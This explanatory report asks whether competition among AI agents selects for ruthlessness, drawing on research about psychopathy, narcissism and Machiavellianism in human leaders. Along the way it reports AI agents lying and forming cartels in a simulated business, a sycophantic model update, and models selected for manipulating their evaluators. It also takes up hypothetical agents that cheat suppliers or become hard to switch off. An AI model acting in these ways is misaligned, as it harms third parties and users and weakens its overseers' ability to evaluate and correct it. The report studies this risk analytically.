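# Whether competition among AI agents selects for ruthlessness, as selection for leadership is said to do

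## The question, and how choosing among candidates changes their traits

Many people believe that ruthless executives and politicians, those who lie, bully and abandon their allies, tend to rise past colleagues who won't. Some AI researchers predict something similar for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps to pursue a task, in the real world or a simulation. They expect that as firms have these agents compete, the ones most willing to deceive and do harm will win more often, and firms will keep and copy the winners.

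Some research supports the belief that selection for leadership favors ruthless people, though less than its popularity suggests. Karen Landay and P. D. Harms pooled the existing studies and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely than others to become business leaders, as they reported in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, imagined a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then run the inbox, then spend from the company's bank accounts, because firms that hold back fall behind. The press has also compared AI to ruthless leaders, as in Gizmodo's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, about a model that earned record profits in a simulated vending business while lying and forming cartels.

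### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the comparison runs as follows:

1. Contests for leadership reward some traits over others.
2. Ruthless traits are among them, or go together with them.
3. AI agents also face contests, in which people or markets keep and copy some agents and drop others.
4. Ruthless AI agents will therefore spread.

The evidence on steps 1 and 2 comes from personality surveys of managers, studies that measured people before they gained power, and experiments on whom people hire to act for them. For step 3, it comes from the choices that users, buyers and developers have made. Step 4 is a prediction, but researchers have tested parts of it by training or copying language models according to their success, and by letting models run simulated businesses.

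The three premises are not enough to support the conclusion. The contests that AI agents face would also have to reward the same traits that human contests reward, and AI models would need dispositions (tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations) that last from the contest to the job. This is why tests of whether models have lasting traits matter.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that competition among AI agents differs from competition for leadership. On its account, organisms had to compete for resources, so natural selection gave them a drive for control, which still shows when people compete to become emperors or dictators. Developers select AI for usefulness, and the paper argues that nothing in that process would produce a desire for power. How far this answers the worry depends on what "ruthless" means.

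### Ruthless for an owner, or for oneself

In this report, "ruthless" means willing to deceive or harm others to achieve a goal, whether one's own or someone else's. An AI agent normally works for a person or firm, called its principal, and its actions also affect third parties such as suppliers, rivals and customers. An agent that lies to a supplier to get its principal a lower price is ruthless on the principal's behalf. Ruthlessness can occur without power-seeking, and vice versa. Power-seeking means trying to gain control over resources or other parties beyond what the assigned task needs, as when an agent collects passwords it has no use for.

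Hendrycks's essay includes both cases. It argues that a business that steals trade secrets or deceives regulators will probably outperform its more principled competitors when the rewards are high and detection is difficult, in which case the harm serves the owner. It also predicts that people will come to depend on AIs that are hard to turn off, which gives the AIs themselves influence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) distinguishes the two less clearly. It describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, but gives the example of an AI manager that behaves in a "ruthless" way by laying off thousands of workers, which an owner might have wanted.

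The reply that firms pick agents for their usefulness addresses only power-seeking. A firm may still find an agent that cheats suppliers more useful than an honest one, at least until someone discovers the cheating.

### What studies of human leaders measure

Research on leaders usually studies ruthlessness through three personality traits, which psychologists call the Dark Triad. Psychopathy involves callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse; Machiavellianism involves cynicism and manipulation; and narcissism involves grandiosity and entitlement. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* describes the traits as non-clinical, and as overlapping but distinct. According to *Is the dark triad always detrimental to firm performance?*, all three share a tendency toward self-promotion, emotional coldness, duplicity and aggressiveness.

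All of these traits are matters of degree. *When it's not safe to be me* explains that psychopathic traits occur at low levels across the ordinary population and meet the clinical definition only in extreme forms or combinations. *What is malevolence?* adds that labels such as "psychopath" depend on fairly arbitrary cut-off points, and that the traits are hard to measure reliably. The reported share of chief executives who "are psychopaths" therefore depends heavily on the chosen cut-off, a problem that comparing average trait levels avoids.

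The questionnaires also blur the distinction between serving an owner and serving oneself. *Examining the mechanisms linking Dark Triad traits to OCB through LMX* lists four aspects of Machiavellianism: distrust of others, desire for control, status aspiration and amoral manipulation. A high score therefore combines willingness to deceive with desire for power. The two may well go together in people, but that is no evidence that they do in an AI model.

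Leader emergence means coming to be seen as a leader or obtaining a leading position, while leader effectiveness means how well a leader then performs. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* ties emergence to getting ahead and appearing leaderlike, and effectiveness to directing the group toward its goals. In Landay and Harms's analysis, people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective as leaders. The distinction applies roughly to AI systems too, since a model can win a place on the market and then serve its users badly.

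### Where selection acts on AI systems

Selection here means any process that keeps, promotes or copies some candidates and drops others according to what they do or seem to be, whether a person or an impersonal market does the sorting. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the longer paper behind Hendrycks's essay, also counts it as natural selection when a developer picks AIs for being competitive. For AI systems, the sorting happens at four main points, and the choosers see different things at each.

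**Reward during training.** OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a model a prompt, scores its responses with a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers choose the signals and their weights, and the scoring then selects among behaviors inside a single model. A business that adapts a model can do the same through fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower examples or rewards. The scores depend on what the model wrote, not on why it wrote it. This matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, nearly identical behavior in training can come from different motivations and lead to radically different outcomes in use. For example, a model that reports its errors out of a general habit of honesty may receive the same reward as one that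 reports them only where a grader will look.

The developer's staff choose which version of a model to release, and they have more information than anyone else: test scores, safety evaluations, the impressions of expert testers, and A/B tests, in which a small share of users tries the new version. Even so, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. At the time, it used its deception evaluations mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It has since promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates by A/B test selects for models that keep users, whatever the developer intends.

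When users and firms choose among AI products, they see prices, answers, their own results and public rankings. They rarely see how an agent treated a third party, who usually has no say in the choice. Rankings can also mislead them. Chatbot Arena is a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site had let a small group of developers test many private versions and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

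Much of an agent's conduct depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. Whoever runs a group of agents can keep the prompts of those that earn the most and discard the rest, based only on profit. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a small market in which new agents, with altered copies of the most profitable agents' prompts, replace those that go bankrupt. Nobody tells the agents what the market pays for or that they can go bankrupt, so their success requires no strategy.

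### The arithmetic of one round

How far does a single round of choosing move a trait? Suppose that choosers rank candidates by some score, such as an interview rating or a profit figure, and take the top few. If the trait and the score follow bell curves and relate to each other in a straight line, then

average shift in the trait = correlation of the trait with the score × selection intensity.

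The shift is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen group's average score exceeds the average of all candidates. The formula holds because candidates who score one standard deviation above average exceed the average on the trait by only a fraction of a standard deviation, on average, and that fraction is the correlation.

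The intensity depends only on the share of candidates chosen. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, a set of lecture notes on breeding, computes it as the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by that share. For the top 1%, the cut-off is 2.33 standard deviations above average, where the curve's height is about 0.0267. Dividing by 0.01 gives an intensity of about 2.67.

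In an invented case where ruthlessness correlates at 0.3 with the score and one candidate in a hundred succeeds, the winners' average ruthlessness is 0.3 × 2.67, or about 0.8, standard deviations above the candidates' average. The average winner is more ruthless than roughly 79% of the candidates. Candidates more than two standard deviations above average in ruthlessness make up about 2% of the pool and about 10% of the winners. But about one winner in five is less ruthless than the average candidate.

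| Share chosen | Selection intensity | Shift if correlation is 0.1 | Shift if correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 0.5% | 2.89 | 0.29 | 0.87 |

Intensity rises slowly as contests get harsher, so the size of the shift depends mostly on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, a shift of 0.8 would need an intensity of 8, and picking one person out of everyone alive gives less than 7. A negative correlation lowers the trait, as happens when choosers can detect ruthlessness and mark candidates down for it. At a correlation of zero, the trait doesn't shift, however harsh the contest. The private testing on Chatbot Arena could raise a developer's published score even when the versions were identical, because the developer was choosing lucky results.

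The correlation can be large if candidates can raise their scores by deceiving whoever chooses among them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models an AI's success as the sum of two independent parts, real capability and manipulation of its evaluators, and finds that selection increases both. If the two parts vary equally, each correlates at about 0.71 with the total, and selecting the top 1% raises the average of each by nearly 1.9 standard deviations. Equal variation is a strong assumption, since it means that differences in manipulation affect success as much as differences in capability do. According to the paper, criteria independent of human judgment could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though systems might still game the criteria.

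### Traits that come along with others

Selection can change a trait even if the trait doesn't help anyone win. If large animals survive better and also have long tails, the survivors will have longer tails than the original population, even though tail length made no difference to survival. Biologists call such traits correlated. *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a textbook note from CSHL Press, describes a case on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, where a drought in 1977 killed most of the finches. The survivors were larger on every trait researchers had measured. Closer analysis showed that selection had favored heavier birds and deeper beaks; beak length may have increased only because it was correlated with those traits.

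Similarly, a board that wants boldness in a leader might get some callousness with it, even if it never valued callousness. Landay and Harms describe psychopathic tendencies as a combination of boldness, which makes a candidate attractive, with impulsivity and a lack of empathy. The market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated provides an AI example with no moral content. When it charged agents for the length of their answers to arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although wrong answers cost nothing. Short answers left out the working that leads to correct ones.

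A shift in traits among the winners doesn't automatically carry over to their successors. In breeding, selecting for one trait changes a correlated trait in the next generation only if the heritable parts of the two traits are correlated (Walsh 2023, *Selection on Multiple Traits*). A company's next chief executive inherits nothing from the last one, and each appointment starts again from the pool of candidates. But a copied AI agent keeps its model and most of its prompt, so shifts in traits could accumulate over repeated rounds of copying.

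### Selection, incentives and the effects of power

Suppose a survey finds that chief executives are more callous than other people. One explanation is selection, if callous people were more likely to become chief executives. Another is incentives, since the job may reward harsh decisions and even a gentle person might make them. Holding power may also change people, so that executives grow callous after their appointment. We can't distinguish these explanations with a survey taken at one moment. They also call for different remedies, because better screening does little to fix a bonus scheme that rewards harm.

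The same separation applies to AI agents, with some differences. An instruction in the system prompt to maximize profit by any means works much like an incentive, because it can change what a model does on one task without changing the model itself. Reward during training resembles an incentive but belongs with selection, because its effects on the model last. A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, normally stay fixed during use, so long tenure would not change the model as it might change a person. New permissions, stored memories and looser supervision can still change its behavior. If the assistant in Hendrycks's story began to cheat after it gained access to the bank accounts, the cause might be the new opportunity rather than selection for ruthlessness. Researchers can test for this kind of effect by comparing identical copies of one model with and without the access, which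 they cannot do with executives.

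## Surveys of dark personality traits among human leaders

Most researchers who study dark traits in leaders give people a personality questionnaire and, at about the same time, record whether those people hold a leadership position, whether others see them as leaders, or how well they lead. Results often differ between studies, so the most useful ones come from meta-analyses, which average the correlations from many studies.

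### Psychopathy

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 independent samples. It found that psychopathic tendencies correlated weakly and positively with emergence as a leader, weakly and negatively with effectiveness as a leader, and moderately and negatively with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire their followers and help them develop.

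Men and women differed in ways the averages don't show. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and got slightly better ratings for effectiveness. Women with these tendencies were about as likely as other women to emerge as leaders, but got worse ratings. The ratings came from supervisors, peers, subordinates and the leaders themselves, according to a press release from Iowa State University (2018). In it, Harms called the gap gender bias. Raters may well have marked women down for conduct they accepted in men. They may also have been judging different conduct. An article in Fortune (2021) described high-scoring men as dominant and aggressive, and high-scoring women as unconventional and rebellious.

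The components of psychopathy have different effects at work. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* measured boldness, meanness and disinhibition (poor impulse control) separately. Employees who saw their manager as bold reported less abusive leadership, while those who saw their manager as mean or disinhibited reported more. People who described themselves as bold also reported better job performance in a later survey. Landay and Harms suggested in their SPSP summary that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies may suit a leader best, because someone with very little boldness may be too afraid to make difficult decisions. If the people choosing leaders reward only boldness, they will still pick people with above-average total scores for psychopathy, even if boldness alone does no harm.

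### What a weak correlation does at the top

How many more highly psychopathic people would a weak correlation put in charge? Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between psychopathy and success in a leadership contest is 0.07. Differences in psychopathy then account for about half of 1% of the differences in success (0.07² = 0.0049). Choosing the top 1% of candidates means a selection intensity of 2.67, so

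shift in average psychopathy = 0.07 × 2.67 ≈ 0.19 standard deviations.

People more than two standard deviations above average make up about 2.3% of the candidates and about 3.5% of the winners, so more than 96% of the winners still score below that level. Credé, quoted in the Iowa State University release, likewise said that nothing suggested psychopaths fill every executive suite.

A career involves more than one contest, though. If five promotions each pick the top tenth of the candidates, with the same correlation of 0.07 and independent luck each time, each promotion raises the average level of the trait by about 0.12 standard deviations. The total rise is about 0.6, and the share of people more than two standard deviations above the original average reaches about 8%. Small advantages can therefore add up if the same trait helps at every step. They add up less if the people who make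 senior appointments know the candidates well and hold callous behavior against them.

### Narcissism and extraversion

Narcissism has a clearer link to becoming a leader. In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and emergence as a leader across 18 samples and 3,131 people, after correcting for measurement error (0.12 before correction). The correlation between narcissism and effectiveness, as rated by other people, was only 0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero.

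These studies measured "emergence" in settings very different from the selection of a chief executive. Twelve of the 18 samples were undergraduates, and a common method was the leaderless group discussion, in which people work on a task together and then rate one another as leaders. The correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer, but there were too few samples to establish that the difference was real. *Dark Personalities in the Workplace* (Schyns, Braun and Wisse, 2019) describes a study in which narcissists' appeal as leaders faded as their peers got to know them, and eventually turned negative.

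Narcissists tend to be extraverted, meaning outgoing, energetic and assertive, and groups tend to choose extraverts as leaders. Grijalva and colleagues therefore asked whether extraversion could explain the whole advantage. They found a correlation of 0.55 between narcissism and extraversion. For extraversion and emergence, they used a correlation of 0.33 from *Personality and leadership* (2002), an earlier meta-analysis. From these correlations we can work out how much narcissism helps among people who are equally extraverted:

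(0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.03.

The advantage disappears. Among equally outgoing people, narcissists were no more likely than others to emerge as leaders.

Groups reward extraversion and get some narcissism along with it, as with the finches' beak length. The people they choose are still more narcissistic than average, but these figures suggest that a board comparing equally outgoing candidates would not favor the more narcissistic ones. However, extraversion includes assertiveness, and narcissism includes the similar trait of dominance, so holding extraversion constant may also remove some of the narcissism.

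The table below applies the selection formula to the three traits. With no selection, the last column would read 2.3% throughout.

| Trait | Correlation with emergence | Average shift among the top 1% | Winners more than two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.07 (assumed) | 0.19 | 3.5% |
| Narcissism | 0.16 | 0.43 | 5.6% |
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.88 | 12% |

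The narcissism row is probably a little too high, because the figure of 0.16 corrects for imperfect impressions, and real choosers have to rely on them. Even so, leadership contests of this kind select for outgoing people far more than for callous ones. They also don't clearly select against kind people. *Personality and leadership* reports a small positive correlation of 0.08 between leadership and agreeableness, the tendency to be warm and cooperative, which is about as large as the figure assumed for psychopathy.

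Among people already in leadership positions, those with moderate narcissism may perform best. Grijalva and colleagues examined six further samples totaling 1,713 people and found that, on average, supervisors rated leaders with middling narcissism highest. The effect was small, and only two of the six samples showed it clearly on their own. The researchers propose that mild narcissism consists mostly of useful confidence, such as believing that one can influence people, while showing off and exploiting others appear only at higher levels.

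Schyns and colleagues report that companies with narcissistic chief executives had more extreme and more variable results and faced more and longer lawsuits, but did not perform better on average. A contest that rewards only the best results selects for people who take large gambles, because a few of them will do extremely well even if such gambles do not improve results on average.

### Machiavellianism

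*Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Marbut, Harms and Credé that drew on 163 samples and 510,925 participants. The researchers found no consistent relationship between Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others deliberately, and attaining a leading position, looking like a leader, or leading effectively. Marbut said that Machiavellians were no less likely than anyone else to get leadership roles, or to have bosses and coworkers who thought them effective.

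Their followers reported more abuse, more burnout and lower job satisfaction, and broke more rules themselves. Machiavellianism accounted for nearly half of the variation in how followers rated their relationship with the leader, and for more than a quarter of the variation in abusive supervision. These correspond to correlations with magnitudes of roughly 0.7 and 0.5, several times larger than any these meta-analyses found for emergence.

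The largest figures probably overstate the harm. Someone who dislikes a leader will rate both the leader's character and behavior badly. Schyns and colleagues warn that studies that take both ratings from the same person can therefore exaggerate the effects of dark traits. A real but smaller effect would still fit the overall pattern, in which Machiavellian managers harm their subordinates without losing much standing with their superiors.

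Highly Machiavellian leaders with long tenure tended to have a reputation for being ethical. Dolan suggests that they may have reshaped their organization's norms or won people over to their worldview. Machiavellians with bad reputations may also have already left, leaving only the more acceptable ones for researchers to survey.

There is little direct evidence on whether groups choose Machiavellians as leaders. Schyns and colleagues found two relevant studies. In one, an experiment, people with medium levels of Machiavellianism were more likely to be chosen as leaders than people with low or high levels. In the other, more Machiavellian people were more likely to have obtained a leadership position. Schyns and colleagues also cite research in which more Machiavellian people were more willing to be dishonest in job interviews, which could help them where interviewers can't check what they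 say.

### Harm to the employer

Callous people mostly don't get better results at work, so performance gives employers little reason to favor dark traits. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 245 samples with 43,907 people, from reports published between 1951 and 2011. Job performance was lower among people with higher Machiavellianism or psychopathy. Those two traits and narcissism, the third in the triad, all went with more counterproductive work behavior, meaning deliberate harm to an organization or its members, such as theft, sabotage or bullying. Together the three traits explained a moderate amount of this misconduct but little of the variation in performance.

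A newer and larger review of psychopathy points to greater harm. In *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, Roth and Klehe (2025) used 166 samples with 49,350 people and concluded that psychopathy substantially reduces task performance. They also found that it reduces helpful behavior beyond the job description and increases counterproductive behavior. However, as Hedrih (2026) points out in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, the underlying studies show only associations, so they don't establish that psychopathy causes these differences.

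Most of the damage was associated with secondary psychopathy, which involves impulsiveness, hostility and poor control of emotions. Primary psychopathy, which is cold, fearless and calculating, is much closer to the popular picture of a ruthless executive, but it had weaker effects. The size of the effects also varied with rank, so an average across all employees may not apply to executives.

Theft, sabotage and bullying mostly harm the employer. A manager who cheats a supplier for the firm's benefit might never score badly on these measures and might even be rated highly for performance. These reviews therefore provide little evidence about whether employers would avoid people who are ruthless only on the employer's behalf.

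### Where the popular figures come from

Fortune's article referred to "the high prevalence of psychopathy in senior management". Iowa State University's release quoted one headline that chief executives have the most psychopaths of any profession and another that one in five chief executives is a psychopath. Such claims come from a handful of studies, few of which examined many chief executives.

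The ranking of professions matches the results of an online survey in which the psychologist Kevin Dutton asked 5,400 people about their occupation and gave them a self-report questionnaire. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) reports that chief executives were among the survey's ten professions with the highest levels of psychopathic traits, along with priests, chefs and civil servants. A ranking by trait level does not show how many people in a profession are psychopaths.

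The "one in five" figure probably comes from a study of 261 corporate professionals by Nathan Brooks, Katarina Fritzon and Simon Croom. According to PFL Research's *The corporate psychopath*, 21% of them had clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits, a share comparable to that in prisons. Sanz-García and colleagues describe the participants as purchasing and supply professionals who were members of an Australian organization, a very different group from chief executives. The threshold was also fairly low. Participants counted as psychopathic if they scored at least 65 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and about 7% of ordinary people would score that high if scores followed a bell curve. The comparison with prisons is not valid either, because studies of prisoners normally use a much stricter test.

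That stricter test is the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, in which a trained assessor uses an interview and background records to score a person on 20 items. Scores run from 0 to 40, and researchers usually treat 30 or more as psychopathy. In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) used this checklist on 203 people whom seven American companies had picked for management development programs. According to Green Left's *Corporate managers have more psychopathic traits, says study* (2011), nearly 4% reached the threshold, compared with 0.2% of the general population. O'Boyle and colleagues trace another common figure, that 3.5% of top executives score very high on psychopathy, to *Snakes in Suits*, a 2006 book by Babiak and Hare.

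Nearly 4% of the 203 participants is about eight people, so by chance alone the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Only 21 of the participants were chief executives, presidents or division presidents, and 45 managed nobody.

Babiak scored every participant himself while working as a consultant to the companies. He had interviewed the participants and spoken about them with their managers and some of their subordinates. Hare reviewed some of the scores, but no one else scored the participants independently. The researchers dropped two items about criminal history, which did not apply, and scaled up the scores on the remaining items.

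In the same study, people with higher psychopathy scores got better ratings from their companies for charisma and presentation, including creativity and strategic thinking, but worse ratings for teamwork, management skills and overall accomplishments. This resembles the split between leader emergence and effectiveness in the meta-analyses, and suggests that the impressions these people made may have helped them more than their results did.

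A rise from 0.2% to 4% would also require much stronger selection than the meta-analyses suggest. If psychopathy follows a bell curve and companies choose the top 1% of candidates, the correlation between psychopathy and success would have to be about 0.5, roughly seven times the 0.07 assumed above. Psychopathy scores may not follow a bell curve that far into the tail, and the two percentages may not be comparable, because they come from different assessors and different versions of the checklist. Either way, the percentages are weak evidence that psychopaths are twenty times as common among managers.

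Sanz-García and colleagues pooled the three available samples from organizations and found that 12.9% of people counted as psychopathic, with a margin of error from 3.2% to 24.7%. The samples were Babiak's managers, the Australian purchasing professionals, and 204 workers at an advertising agency, almost half of them in low-level jobs. The rate was 8.1% among university students and 1.9% in community samples. For the population as a whole, studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist or one of its versions averaged 1.2%, while those that used other tests averaged 5.4%, so the estimate can depend as much on the test as on the group sampled.

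The claim that managers have somewhat more psychopathic traits than other people has better support. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* reports an online survey of 3,388 people in which those in managerial positions scored higher on psychopathic traits, although most of the relationships in the survey were small or at best medium. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, called the evidence for more psychopathy in business "still tentative". It noted that one study often cited as evidence had compared executives with psychiatric and forensic populations using scales designed for other traits, such as narcissism.

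### What the surveys leave open

Most studies in this field ask people about themselves at a single point in time, according to *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of research on dark traits in organizations. Self-reports are a particular problem with narcissists, who tend to overrate themselves. Grijalva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between narcissism and leadership effectiveness when leaders rated themselves, but only 0.04 when supervisors rated them. The wording of the questionnaires can also produce part of the link between narcissism and leadership. One narcissism item asks whether people have "a natural talent for influencing people", and those who already lead have good reason to agree.

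Who rates a leader affects who gets promoted as well as how accurate the ratings are. Marbut told Dolan that peers and supervisors tend not to realize how bad the worst Machiavellian leaders are, while the people working under those leaders suffer. Supervisors usually decide promotions, so subordinates, who have the best information, often have the least say.

A correlation between dark traits and holding power also does not show who sought powerful positions. Schyns and colleagues cite research suggesting that people with dark traits find power, wealth and admiration especially appealing. If they seek promotion more often, they could end up overrepresented among leaders even if the people choosing leaders are indifferent to their character. This self-selection has no obvious counterpart for AI models, which do not apply for their jobs.

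Surveys of current leaders also miss people who rose to leadership and then lost their positions. If callous managers win promotion quickly but soon lose their jobs, later surveys will include few of them, and researchers will underestimate how much callousness helped them rise. Researchers could also overestimate its effect if power makes people more callous or more willing to admit to callousness. To find out which came first, researchers need to measure people before they have any power and then see who gets it, as Cameron Anderson and colleagues did in a study that followed people for 14 years.

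## Studies that measured personality before people gained power

If researchers measure personality while people are still students, before any of them has held much power, they know that power did not produce the traits. They then have to wait years for the students' careers to develop.

### Fourteen years after college

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage*, used personality questionnaires that students at American universities had filled in for extra course credit. In 2018, at least 10 years later (about 14 on average), the researchers tracked down former students and measured how much power they had at work. The researchers ran two such studies and registered the analysis plan for each in advance, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

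The researchers were mainly interested in disagreeableness, a fairly stable tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. Disagreeable people are also more inclined to deceive and manipulate others for their own gain, so the trait is close to ruthlessness, though it also includes plain rudeness. For comparison, they looked at extraversion, which earlier work had linked to higher rank.

The 457 participants in the first study rated their influence over important decisions and their ability to reward or punish subordinates, and reported their rank in the hierarchy. The researchers combined these answers into one power score. In the second study, 214 new participants rated themselves and 540 of their coworkers rated them too, which guards against people exaggerating their own importance. The self-ratings and coworker ratings agreed well.

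| Trait measured in college | Effect on later power, first study | Effect on later power, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |
| Disagreeableness | 0.045 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.15) |

Each figure gives the difference in power, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on the trait but score the same on the other trait. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Extraverts had clearly gained more power, while disagreeable people had gained about as much as everyone else. Moderately disagreeable people had no advantage either. The result was similar for men and women, for white and nonwhite participants, and in large and small organizations.

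The researchers found no reliable advantage for disagreeable people in organizations whose culture participants rated as more aggressive, mean, political and selfish. The estimates in both studies leaned slightly toward an advantage, so a small one remains possible.

Averaging the two studies' estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of disagreeableness of about 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11. That range includes the correlation of 0.07 assumed earlier for psychopathy, so the results are compatible with the weak positive link in the meta-analyses. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.07 would take about 1,600 people, and the two studies together had 671. But the results do rule out, at least for people like those studied, an advantage for disagreeable people anywhere near as large as the one extraverts have.

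### Why disagreeable people broke even

In the second study, participants and coworkers also rated how participants behaved at work, using 35 items that covered four kinds of behavior. Dominant-aggressive behavior meant getting one's way through fear. *Selfish and combative people don't actually get ahead at work* (Reynolds, 2020) quotes one item: "I am willing to bully others to achieve important goals". Political behavior included building alliances with influential people, communal behavior meant caring about and helping others, and competent behavior meant doing the job well.

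| Behavior at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with earlier extraversion | Correlation with earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-aggressive | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Political | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| Communal | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Competent | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.11 |

People who did more of any of these four things had more power, and extraverts did more of all four. Disagreeable people intimidated others more but were less generous. Anderson and colleagues estimated that, for each standard deviation of disagreeableness, the extra aggression was associated with about 0.11 standard deviations more power and the lower generosity with about 0.16 less, so the two roughly cancel.

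Each of those estimates is the product of two steps, from disagreeableness to the behavior and from the behavior to power. For aggression, dividing the estimate of 0.11 by the first step, 0.22, gives about 0.5 for the second. So among equally generous people, those one standard deviation more aggressive had roughly half a standard deviation more power. The simple correlation between aggression and power is lower, at 0.21, because aggressive people tended to be less generous. On these figures, someone who could frighten rivals and still be kind to colleagues would tend to have a lot of power, but few disagreeable people seem to manage both. An AI agent might not face the same trade-off, since a developer could try to train it to be hard on third parties and helpful to its principal.

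The explanation is less well supported than the main result, because the researchers measured behavior and power at the same time, in 2018, and partly through the same coworkers. People may have gained power by intimidating others, or they may have felt free to intimidate others once they had power.

### Whether power made people more disagreeable

Anderson and colleagues suggest that when a chief executive or politician behaves badly, holding power may be the cause. They base this on earlier work, some of it Anderson's own, and their new data give the idea only mixed support.

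The researchers measured personality again in 2018, when participants already held their positions, and disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. If power had made people more disagreeable, and they had been willing to say so, the more powerful participants should have scored higher by then. But in the ratings of behavior, powerful people did intimidate others somewhat more. Power may change how people treat their colleagues without changing how they describe their own character. Making people more disagreeable may also take more power than most of these participants had.

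### Who is missing from the two studies

For the first study, the researchers emailed 1,558 former students, and 32.5% of them completed the survey. Many of the addresses were probably out of date, so the response rate among people who saw the message was likely higher. Those who answered had the same average personality scores as those who didn't, which is some evidence that they were representative. But the survey could still have missed a real advantage to being disagreeable. If disagreeable people who had done well were too busy to answer, and those who had done badly were not, the average scores could still match.

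All the participants had attended selective universities in the United States. Their average age was about 38, and few people run a large organization at that age. The first study also left out the self-employed and anyone in an organization with fewer than five employees, which would exclude some founders. The results therefore mostly concern people in mid-level positions, while the popular belief is about people at the top of organizations.

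### Chief executives tested at 18

Military service was compulsory for men in Sweden, and the army tested nearly all of them at 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, linked the results for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to company registers. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

The records cover height, cognitive ability from written tests, and what the researchers call noncognitive ability, which a psychologist assessed in an interview. The psychologist looked for willingness to take responsibility, independence, an outgoing character, persistence, emotional stability and initiative. Noncognitive ability overlaps with extraversion and calmness under stress. The records contain no measure of agreeableness, honesty or any of the dark traits.

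The median chief executive of a company with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 92% of men in the interview and 83% in cognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. Of the three traits, the interview score best predicted who would become a chief executive. Founders and heirs who ran family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than the heads of nonfamily firms.

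These figures give an idea of how strong selection is at the very top. Judging by the counts that Adams and colleagues report, about 150 of the 1.3 million men ran a large company, or roughly one in 9,000. Choosing one in 9,000 means a selection intensity of about 4. The heads of large companies averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above other men in the interview, so the formula from the first section implies

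correlation = average shift ÷ selection intensity ≈ 1.2 / 4 = 0.3.

That is close to the correlation of 0.33 between extraversion and leadership in the meta-analysis of leaders' personalities. If disagreeableness helps at the top as much as it did among Anderson's former students, then at the best estimate of 0.04, the heads of large companies would be about 0.16 standard deviations more disagreeable than the average man. At 0.11, the upper end of the interval, they would be about 0.44 standard deviations more disagreeable, and around 6% of them would be more than two standard deviations above average, compared with 2.3% of all men. For ruthless people to dominate the largest companies, ruthlessness would have to help far more in the last few promotions than in the earlier ones, which none of these studies tests.

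The one Swedish clue about agreeableness comes from later research, mentioned by Adams and colleagues, in which the army tried out a fuller personality test. Successful applicants to the military academy scored high on extraversion and emotional stability, but were about as agreeable as a comparison group. This matches the American pattern, although training as an officer is very different from running a company.

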